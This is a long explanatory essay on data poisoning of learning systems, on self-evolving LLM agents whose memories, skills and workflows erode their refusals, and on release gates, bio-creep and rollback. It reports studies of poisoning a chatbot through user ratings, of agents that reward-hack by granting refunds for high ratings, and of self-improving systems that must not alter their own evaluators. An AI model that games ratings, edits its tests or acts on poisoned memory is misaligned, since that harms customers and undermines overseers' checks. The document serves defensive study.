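Ordinary users change what a model learns by accident, but attackers can do it deliberately. Supplying training data to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how advanced groups of spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

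Suppose a filter uses the running estimate from earlier to track the chance that a sender's messages are spam, and blocks the sender if the estimate is above 80%. Honest users report 90% of the messages as spam. If attackers supply a fifth of all reports on this sender and always answer "not spam", the estimate settles around 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, and the messages get through. The step size η affects only how quickly the estimate reaches that level.

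Poisoned data does the most damage when it always pushes in the same direction. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker with a limited budget, who can use it to shift the average of the data or make the data more erratic. It also distinguishes attacks on a few rounds of learning from attacks that continue. In the running estimate, random errors largely cancel out, so at η = 0.01 a constant shift causes about 200 times as much squared error in the long run as random errors of the same average squared size. The effect of an attack also fades as honest reports on the same sender come in, unless the attack continues.

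Attacks are easier when the honest data is noisy. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) tested search rankings that learn from clicks on many participants' devices. Hostile participants could do significant damage with only 20% of the devices when clicks were a noisy guide to relevance, but they needed many more when clicks were a perfect guide.

Even on a popular chatbot, where each user supplies very little of the feedback, an attacker may be able to change what the model learns. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this on an open language model with seven billion parameters. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the replies, as any user can. They mixed 100 poisoned examples that favoured false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones and trained the model on the mixture. In multiple-choice questions, the model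 then picked the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% without the attack.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model towards one answer, while most ordinary feedback is about something else and pushes it in unrelated directions. Similarly, honest reports about other senders don't correct the spam filter's estimate for this sender.

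In a separate test, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 made the model leave out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to coding questions. Code like this runs normally, so a programmer might well accept it, and a system trained on what programmers accept would count it as a success. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a release gate that relied on such a test would probably approve the model.

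Other results were weaker. When the team asked about an invented animal without offering a choice of answers, the model repeated the false claim only after much heavier poisoning, and then in 16% of answers. A second training method produced false claims in only 5% of open-ended answers. Commercial chatbots may also have protections that the open models lacked.

### Why slow attacks are harder to notice

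Spam levels vary from day to day, so a filter's operators have to tolerate small changes or they would reject most updates. Suppose a release gate rejects any version that lets through at least one percentage point more spam than the previous night's. It would block an attack that added five points at once, but an attack that added 0.3 points a night would pass every time, and after 30 nights the filter would let through nine points more spam.

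The gate fails here because the standard it compares against shifts along with the filter. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists fraud detection among the real-time learning systems that could face such attacks. But it discusses gradual poisoning as a topic for future research, so it is not evidence that these attacks are already common.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or small group can contribute to the training data, which addresses the problem before training. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to classify a fixed "golden" set of examples correctly. The fixed set protects better against a slow attack, as long as it includes the kind of message the attackers want to get through.

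### Fixed targets and moving ones

Freezing a model gives attackers fewer chances to poison it. False reports can't affect it until the next retraining, and people then have time to inspect the data. They still have to look carefully, because a small share of malicious data can be enough to ruin a model. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless.

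But a frozen model gives attackers a fixed target to study. Bursztein describes underground services that let criminals test malicious files against antivirus programs until one gets through. If attackers need five days to find a trick and defenders release a new model every 90 days, the trick works for up to 85 days. With weekly releases, it works for up to two. This is the defenders' case for fast adaptation against spam, malware and fraud. In most other uses, people don't change their behavior to exploit the model's weaknesses.

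The size of this advantage depends on how easily attackers can experiment. The security software maker Kaspersky says on its research site, Securelist, that poisoning is far more dangerous to its spam model than specially crafted messages. The model is only one part of a larger system, so outsiders can't query it directly. Operators can partly protect a frozen model in the same way by limiting how often anyone can test it and revealing little about why it rejected something.

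Fast updating also helps only if labeled examples of a new attack arrive in time. Email users can report a new kind of spam as soon as they read it, so a filter can learn about it the same day. Fraud labels arrive much later, so retraining on them more often could not have stopped the coordinated attack in the Coinbase replay.

Detecting unusual behaviour can fill part of this gap because it doesn't require labels. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began using Google's cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency without paying. Google had not anticipated this, but mining changed the machines' activity so sharply that an anomaly detector detected it.

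Some of the largest improvements still come from engineers. GlockApps' *Gmail's Biggest Security Update* quotes Google's results from replacing the part of Gmail's spam classifier that converts text into numbers. The new component, which relies on the visual similarity of words, raised spam detection by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. A change like this can catch a whole group of related disguised spellings, whereas a filter that learns from reports may need examples of each one first.

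Defenders can also combine the two approaches. Gmail uses several classifiers alongside a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer has to get past all of them. In such a filter, sender scores could update within the hour while engineers released the main classifier every few months. A flood of false reports would then distort only the sender scores, until engineers used those reports to retrain the classifier.

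## Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

A spam filter that updates its sender scores can change what it blocks even while its main classifier stays fixed. Similarly, an agent built on a language model can change its behaviour without changing the model, by saving notes on past cases, drawing lessons from them, writing its own tools and rearranging the steps it follows. These changes may improve the agent, but they can also cause behaviour drift.

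### How an agent changes without retraining

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent's state as θ = (M, mem, T, W). M is the language model, mem is the memory, T is the set of tools, and W is the workflow, meaning the order of the steps and the way the agent combines their results. After each task, the state changes by the rule

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The new state θ′ depends on the old state θ, the record of what happened (τ) and the feedback (r), such as a customer's rating. The function f is whatever procedure the developer uses to turn this record and feedback into changes to one or more parts of the agent.

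Suppose an agent answers customers of an online shop. After each conversation, a program saves a summary of what the agent did and how the customer rated it. When a new customer writes, the program finds the most similar summaries and adds them to the prompt. Because the model's answer depends on the whole prompt, new summaries can change its answer to the same message. The agent can also save a skill, which is a procedure for later tasks, usually stored as a text file.

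Several products of 2026 have such a memory. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all of which can use saved skills. Hermes also has a built-in background review that writes skills. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to the user's files and online services, keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and edits directly.

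### Agents that stop refusing

Shao and colleagues call it misevolution when an agent's changes to itself cause unintended harm. They tested all four parts of the agent, starting with the parameters. In one method, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from running the code. Every model that trained on tasks it had created became less safe in tests. When the team ran the coding method for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites, much as models forget old skills when they train on new data.

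The memory experiment produced a larger change without changing the model's parameters. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, did three rounds of work on 50 software problems and saved the strategies it drew from them. The team then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Adding the saved strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests in the test with saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success.

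The strategies also made the prompt much longer, which weakens this comparison. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether length alone could explain such a decline. They gave agents memories from harmless web and household tasks, then made harmful requests. All seven models complied more often on all three tests. In a version where the memory grew during use, compliance on one web test rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the memories.

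Memories of harmless tasks describe how to get things done and contain no examples of when to refuse. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents even less safe. But the agents became less safe partly because they became more competent. Some memories mainly helped an agent format its commands correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it would previously have bungled. This was the main cause in 39% of the failures the team examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test.

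A growing memory can also cause harm even when every request is innocent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment and later includes them in a reply to another patient. To measure this kind of failure, the team saved copies of an agent's memory at different sizes and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without memory. In two simulated offices, agents that searched their whole memory reached violation rates of 30% to 50% as it grew. An agent that used only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates in ordinary use would be lower, because the team chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot.

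The comparison without memory is essential because violations can increase for other reasons. In another test, the team had an agent handle real emails from the energy company Enron as the company approached collapse. Violations increased with or without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

### How an agent learns to give refunds

Shao and colleagues also tested whether an agent would copy whatever had earned good ratings before. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In customer service, a success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. If past refunds had earned high scores, an agent might offer a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In a medical case, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured someone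 who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

The average rate of unsafe answers across the seven models rose from zero without the memories to about 72% with them. The team also simulated a service agent that built up its own memory over 100 conversations. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

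Three premises in the case for automatic adaptation fail here. High ratings don't represent what the shop wants (Premise 5), the agent's own refunds produce them (Premise 4), and nobody reviews the lesson before the agent acts on it (Premise 6). This is reward hacking, as in Cursor's coding model, but the agent learned it without a training run. Once refunds dominate its memory, the agent also has fewer chances to discover that a clear explanation would have satisfied the customer.

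The experiment shows that this can happen, but it gives a poor estimate of how often. The researchers wrote the memories in the 40 cases by hand, and the simulation tracked only one model. In one published prompt, they told simulated customers to give a high score only if a sales representative lied about the product, which is harsher than most real feedback. *SEABench* (2026) notes that Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after they changed but did not trace individual failures to particular changes, so chance or other factors may explain some of them.

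In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models. The work comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the earlier study and shares some of its researchers, so it isn't an independent check. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models, without and then with the memories. Each area has ten cases, so one case changes the share by ten percentage points.

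| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that the memories did not affect, so the failure isn't inevitable. In customer service, the other seven models all went from at most 10% to at least 90%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with more harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which suggests that its memory can still affect its behavior, even though it resisted pursuing good ratings. These results may not apply to models released since.

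Biased user feedback can make an agent less safe over time. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models over three rounds, after giving them memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. Without user feedback, the average share of unsafe answers was 76%, 75% and 80%, with no clear trend. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, the share rose from 72% to 85% and then 88%.

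### Unsafe tools, skills and workflows

An agent that writes a tool for one task may reuse it in another where it is dangerous. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool to unpack an archive, a file that bundles other files together, and then has to unpack an archive that might contain a file name pointing outside the chosen folder. A careless tool could then overwrite part of the system. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Liu and colleagues found rates of 24% to 56% in newer models, though they counted only cases in which the agent reused its stored tool.

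A tool can be unsafe even without a programming error. In another example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could be enough to identify a patient.

Agents did even worse with other people's code. Shao and colleagues made 371 test cases by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, the newer models accepted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects.

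A skill that an agent saves for one user can later harm another. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks Claude Code to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent sends that person's settings too. The same request is safe if the agent doesn't have the saved skill.

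The team tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills, on sequences of tasks that included nine malicious ones. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 of the combinations later caused harm in a new session where all the requests were harmless. Learning skills also made the agent better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness would probably keep the skills. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results are weak evidence about how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.

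In the workflow test, Shao and colleagues used a program to improve how an agent solved ordinary coding problems over 20 rounds. The best workflow it found made three separate attempts and combined them into one answer. With this harmless-looking workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Choosing one answer from three attempts may explain most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the final step selects any answer that contains code over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts were independent, this would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match is partly luck. The final step also tended to choose the most detailed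 answer, which for malicious code could be the most harmful one.

### When an agent's changes do no harm

Some agents have become slightly safer by changing themselves. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The team then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each with 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The share of successful attacks fell from 53% to 33% for the weakest model and from 23% to 13% for another. For each of the other two, one fewer attack succeeded.

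The likely reason is that the agents read Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety. An agent that spent two days reading complaints from customers who wanted refunds might have learned something different.

Agents can also write tools for safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes, reuses and improves programs that check whether another agent's actions are dangerous. EVOLVE scored an F1 of 0.86 to 0.92 across three test sets and four language models, ahead of four existing defences in every combination of test set and model. Learning to detect danger is a safer goal than learning to finish tasks, but EVOLVE's tools also had flaws.

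People sometimes blame memory for failures it didn't cause. In half of Xie and colleagues' tests, agents used tools such as email, and the two models that the team ran both with and without memory failed about as often either way. In the other half, agents answered questions, and memory made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of the first-round questions without memory and 67% with it.

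### How much the safeguards restored

The easiest safeguard to add is a reminder in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents to use memories only as reference and to make their own decisions. For tools and workflows, they told agents to consider safety before accepting a project or combining answers.

| What changed | Measure | Before the change | After the change | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
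| Coding agent's memory | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Hand-written memories, seven models | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The reminder undid a little over a quarter of the damage for the first two and about the same share for the workflow. Changed parameters were harder to repair. Extra safety training raised a self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

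A reminder worked better against malicious projects, raising one Qwen3 model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%. Liu and colleagues found that results varied widely with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects fell from 86% to 3%, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 barely improved, from 88% to 87%. Reminders about memory were just as unreliable. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales.

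Operators can also change what the memory contains. Zhao and colleagues added examples of the agent refusing harmful requests, which largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Xie and colleagues instead let agents correct misleading memories before answering and, for questions, search the web to check them. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe answers in the first round from 67% to 19%, while a safety reminder cut them to 46%. After three rounds with biased ratings, the rate was still 30%, and most models got worse at spotting misleading entries over time.

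Mao and colleagues got stronger results by checking skills twice. When the agent writes a skill, a separate model looks for unsafe steps and deletes or narrows them. When a later task needs a skill, a program ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk and retires those that lead to harm. In tests on OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The first check sometimes deleted useful steps, so a second version also tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks. This version reduced harm by 16 percentage points and kept the agent's success rate in the new session within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

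Al-Tawaha and colleagues check memories when the agent retrieves them. Before the agent answers, a program predicts whether those memories will lead to a violation, and if so the agent can answer without them. The program caught about 97% of violations at the simulated medical practice and 98% at a university office. Its F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.57 imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so the agent would often lose memories it needed.

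Even tools written for safety need an audit. Yang and colleagues found security flaws in more than 20% of the checking tools that EVOLVE first wrote with two of the models. A separate auditing agent reduced the share of flawed programming tools from 45% to 8% with one model, and the share of flawed finance tools from 16% to 2% with the other. A language model judged which tools were flawed, so it may have missed some problems.

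### Whether readable memory is easier to undo

When an agent writes in a text file that refunds bring good ratings, a person can read that lesson and delete it in seconds without changing the model. No one could find the same lesson by reading through a model's several billion parameters. An operator can also run the same request with and without a suspect note to see whether the note changed the answer. Testing the effect of one training example this way would usually require training the model again.

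Reading the memory often isn't enough to find the fault, though. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved reliably without memory but failed with it. A language model compared the two runs to find where they diverged and why. It traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the rest. The memory itself was wrong in only 20% of cases. In others, for example, a correct note didn't apply to the task. A reviewer who read only that note would have approved it, along with each of the harmless memories that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe.

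The changes may also be scattered. On Moltbook, OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six forms, including notes, logs, skills, code and their core instructions. Someone who inspected only the memory folder would miss most of these.

Deleting a bad memory doesn't remove what the agent has since derived from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that malicious content can spread and be hard to remove, and it lists the lack of checks after deletion among the main gaps in current methods. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing what agents derive from bad memories, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. They also note that harmless information can become dangerous when its role changes, for example when a note about one customer becomes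 a rule for all customers.

Saving regular copies of the memory helps only if someone judges them by the right measure. *MemSkill* (2026) describes an agent that saves its skills after every round of changes and returns to the best earlier set if the new one performs worse. If the shop's agent did this and measured performance by ratings, it would keep the refund habit, because refunds raise the ratings.

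Suppose instead that the shop's staff notice the refunds at round 80. Deleting only the note from the first unreasonable refund would leave about 20 rounds of later notes, and perhaps a general rule the agent drew from them. The staff would have to restore the memory from round 50 and rebuild the later notes without the bad refunds. They could do this only if they had kept the original conversations as well as the agent's summaries.

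## Limits on self-updating: tests, fixed references and rollback

A system can get much worse over a series of updates even if the release gate applies its rule correctly to each one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug research, where a new drug sometimes only has to be almost as good as the last one, so a series of approved drugs can end up much worse than the first. Bio-creep casts doubt on Premise 6 in the case for automatic adaptation, that operators or automatic checks catch bad updates before they do much harm.

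### Twenty approved steps downwards

Suppose a hospital judges a model by its specificity and its sensitivity (recall). An update passes the gate if it improves at least one of the two measures and lowers neither by more than 0.05. The first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125. The second raises sensitivity by 0.0125 and lowers specificity by 0.025. Both pass, but together they lower each measure by 0.0125. After ten such pairs, each measure has fallen by 0.125. A model that used to detect 80 of every 100 sick patients now detects 67 or 68, and it raises more false alarms.

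This can happen without anyone cheating. A manufacturer might drop an expensive input one year and simplify the calculation the next, accepting a small loss each time.

Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern over 200 rounds. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, the developer kept retraining one model on a growing dataset, so most updates helped. The table gives the sensitivity that five approval rules achieved.

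| Approval rule | Final, updates slowly worsen | Final, updates worsen and improve by turns | Average over the run, updates mostly help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with every earlier approved version, under a limited error allowance | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
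| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |

When the gate compared each update with the last approved version, its standard fell as the model got worse. It approved about nine of the slowly worsening updates, and both measures dropped by about 0.07. But the same rule did best in the second simulation, so this gradual decline, called bio-creep, depends on a steady supply of slightly worse updates.

Comparing each update with the first version prevented the slow decline, but once the model had improved, an update much worse than the current version could still beat the original. In the second simulation, this rule approved about 42 updates, both good and bad. Never updating was the safest choice in the first simulation and the worst in the other two.

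Comparing each update with every earlier approved version avoided both mistakes, but it was slow. In the third simulation, this rule's average sensitivity was about ten points lower than that of approving every update, although the two rules ended with almost the same sensitivity.

Any test can approve a bad update by chance. If each test has a 5% risk of doing so and the tests are independent, a developer who submits 50 bad updates has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues therefore set an error allowance of at most 0.2 bad approvals, on average, in any 15 rounds. Each test uses up an amount equal to its own risk of a wrong approval, so with one update per round and an even split, that risk would have to be about 1.3%. The gate gets the amount back once the test is more than 15 rounds old. Otherwise, the allowance would run down and the gate would eventually approve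 almost nothing.

### When old test results lose their value

These rules assume that a version that tests better today will still be better tomorrow. In a further simulation, the proposed updates were worse than the current model on average but better at certain times, when some of them passed the strict rule. Final sensitivity was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a model that was never updated, although the gap over the whole run was only about two points. A bank could make the same mistake by testing a model in December and relying on it in January.

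Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a program that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval rules, ranging from accepting every update to trusting no model, and combines their choices. After each round it multiplies a rule's weight by e^(−λL), where L is the rule's latest average error and λ sets how fast the program learns. With λ at 1.6, a rule whose error is 0.2 higher than another's loses 27% of its relative weight in a round. If that gap persists for ten rounds, its relative weight falls to 4% of the starting value.

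The program can also decline to make a prediction and pass the case to a person, which counts as a fixed loss. If every model gets worse, the program passes more cases to people, which keeps the average loss close to that fixed loss as long as conditions don't change too much between rounds. Feng concludes that without this option, neither a frozen model nor any of the approval rules is necessarily safe in a changing world.

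In a test on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, the error score of a frozen model for predicting deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over a decade. Approving every quarterly retraining without a check gave the lowest average score, 0.075, and Feng's program came close at about 0.08. On Yelp reviews, a frozen model's star-rating predictions were off by 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 by the end. Testing each update worked best on that data, and the program again came close. The program is useful when nobody knows in advance which rule will suit the data. But it needs correct labels from a representative sample in every round, which a bank that waits weeks for fraud labels doesn't have.

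### Tests that wear out

A test set also becomes less reliable when developers keep reusing it. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who started with the best possible model and tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, keeping those that seemed to work. At least one worse model passed an ordinary test in 75% of the runs. By the end, AUROC had risen by at least 0.02 according to the test, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

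The developer learned only whether each change had passed, but could still use that result to choose the next one. With fifteen yes-or-no results, the paths the developer might take include 32,767 different tests, and the simplest correction divides the allowed error rate among all of them. When most changes were good, this correction approved two changes on average. A method that accounted for the similarity between successive models approved 5.5, and AUROC reached 0.80 instead of 0.75.

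Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools face the same trade-off. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) ran such agents for 30 rounds on question-answering and coding tasks. A simple gate accepted any change that scored higher on a validation set, and on average 46% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. Two strict gates accepted a total of three changes across all runs. The team's own method tolerates small losses and uses more of its error allowance on promising changes. Only 2.8% of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

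The simple gate's mistakes did less harm than that comparison suggests, since its agents finished an average of 23.6 points above their starting scores, against 24.8 for the new method. The new method's guarantee is also much looser than its results. At the experiment's settings, the method guarantees that on average at most 30% of accepted changes lower the score by ten points or more. Because the method compares each change only with the current version, the guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep.

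A stricter approach divides one error allowance among all the tests in the system's life. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the error risk of test number k to 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. In 2,000 simulated runs, the method never accepted a change that failed to help, whereas a quick screening test did so in 76.5% of runs. The final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, with 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each change also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations. The shrinking allowance also makes real improvements harder to recognise. In another setting, the chance of accepting a useful change of a given size was 29% with a fixed 5% test, but only 5% by the tenth test under the shrinking allowance. *PACE* (2026) also reports that a correction across rounds sometimes missed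 the genuine improvement entirely.

Some gates can't approve any update once an agent performs well enough. The rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent's gains on tasks it used to fail to outweigh the largest loss the gate allows on other tasks, plus measurement error. If the gate allows the success rate on the other tasks to fall by five points and the measurement error is two points, an agent that fails 10% of its tasks must gain more than 6.5 points overall, which means fixing about two-thirds of its failures. An agent that fails 5% must gain more than 6.75 points but can gain at most five. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed loss, lets the gate approve updates to better agents, but smaller gains take more testing to confirm.

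### Updates that are safe only separately

Even accurate tests of individual updates can miss a fault that two updates cause together. In an example from *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one update adds Bob to a group with access to an agent's stored bank accounts, and another stores a new account. Neither update exposes anything by itself, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

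The team tested pairs of updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools. Each update was safe and useful on its own. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) led to unsafe behaviour, compared with 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) on a broader set of tasks. The team also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every pair within each set was safe.

A gate soon becomes unable to test every combination of an agent's stored items, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of items. An agent with ten items of each of three kinds has 1,300 possible combinations of items of different kinds, and one with 20 of each has 9,200. Zhang and colleagues instead check a combination when the agent is about to act on it. This cut the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.3%, and the check ran on between a fifth and a third of actions.

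### Running the new version beside the old one

Operators can also observe how a new version behaves before they rely on it. In a shadow run, the bank's old and new models both score every payment, but only the old model's decisions take effect. This reveals crashes and sudden jumps in the share of payments the new model would block, before they affect any customer. Once labels arrive, the bank can check the payments that the old model approved and the new one would have blocked. It can't check the reverse, because blocked payments get no labels.

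A shadow run also can't show how people will react to a model, because they don't see its output. For example, it can't show whether doctors would start ignoring a model that gives too many warnings. Agents are even harder to test this way, since a shadow copy can't send a real email and wait for the reply.

A staged release, which extends an A/B test from 1% of payments to perhaps 10% and then to all of them, does show these reactions. But a fault that users enjoy, such as flattery or an unnecessary refund, will look like a success. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists staged release, tests for lost abilities and clear rollback rules among the things researchers have yet to develop for agents that change themselves.

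A staged release usually compares a new version only with the one before it, so it can miss bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over successive updates. A fixed test set can reveal this decline or a slow poisoning attack, but not a weakness against kinds of fraud that appeared after the set was created.

Operators can compare the live model with a frozen copy of the approved one on current cases, including new kinds. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two procedures that keep adjusting a model while guaranteeing that it stays within a set margin of the frozen one. Both outperformed the frozen model at predicting the risk of chronic lung disease. But the frozen model can also become less accurate over time. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, a live model that stays close to it may be much less accurate than the approved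 model was at first. The operator should also keep the best later version for comparison, much as the strict rule in Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations did.

A good average can also hide harm to a minority of patients, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns. If an update raises accuracy by two points for 90% of patients and lowers it by ten points for the rest, the average still rises by 0.8 points. The operator has to choose which groups to check, and small groups take longer to produce enough cases for a check.

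### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a new version causes a serious harm once in 10,000 cases. A trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no such harm. The chance is still 37% with 10,000 cases, and falls to 5% only with about 30,000. After a full release, the bank's million payments a day would include about 100 of these harms.

As a rough rule, if a trial of n cases shows no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n. After finding no bad changes in 2,000 runs, Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on the rate at 0.19%, using a slightly different formula.

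Even 30,000 cases may be too few to show that the new version is worse than the old one. If the old version causes the same harm half as often, the bank should expect three harmful cases from the new version and one or two from the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone also has to recognise the harm, which may take weeks if the labels are late.

The calculation is valid only if the trial resembles later use. A trial on November payments, however many, would not reveal a fault that affects only Christmas shopping, or a weakness that criminals haven't yet found. Writing test cases to provoke a rare harm is far more efficient than waiting for one to occur, but testers have to think of the harm first.

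### Limits on movement, and rollback

Some limits reduce harm even if nobody detects the fault. An operator can restrict how far parameters move from their approved values, as engineers do in adaptive control. With a limit of 20% either way, the bank's estimate of the shop's typical order would have stopped at £48 when the amounts arrived in pence, instead of rising from £40 to about £2,600. The limit has to apply to the total distance from the approved value, because a limit of 1% above the previous day's value would still let the estimate rise by 35% in a month.

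Small changes to a model's weights can still do damage, as the model with two weights showed. For text, the size of an edit means very little, since deleting the word "not" can reverse an agent's instructions. An operator can instead list the parts that the system may change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that it can block useful changes. The list should not include the tests. Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the system can't alter the program that evaluates it, the test data or the record of how much error allowance it has used.

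Automatic rollback restores an earlier version when a measure crosses a limit. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, with a rollback plan for every update. Automatic rollback works best for measures that are available quickly and based on many cases. If a model normally blocks 5% of payments, that share varies by chance by only about 0.2 percentage points among 10,000 payments, so a limit of 6% would almost never trigger by accident. But only about four of those payments would be frauds, which is too few to distinguish a drop in recall from bad luck with any sensible threshold.

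A real wave of fraud could also push the share above 6%, and the program would remove the new model just when the bank needed it. Comparing the two versions on the same day's payments avoids this. When outcomes take too long to observe, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome. A hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival after five days, which would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

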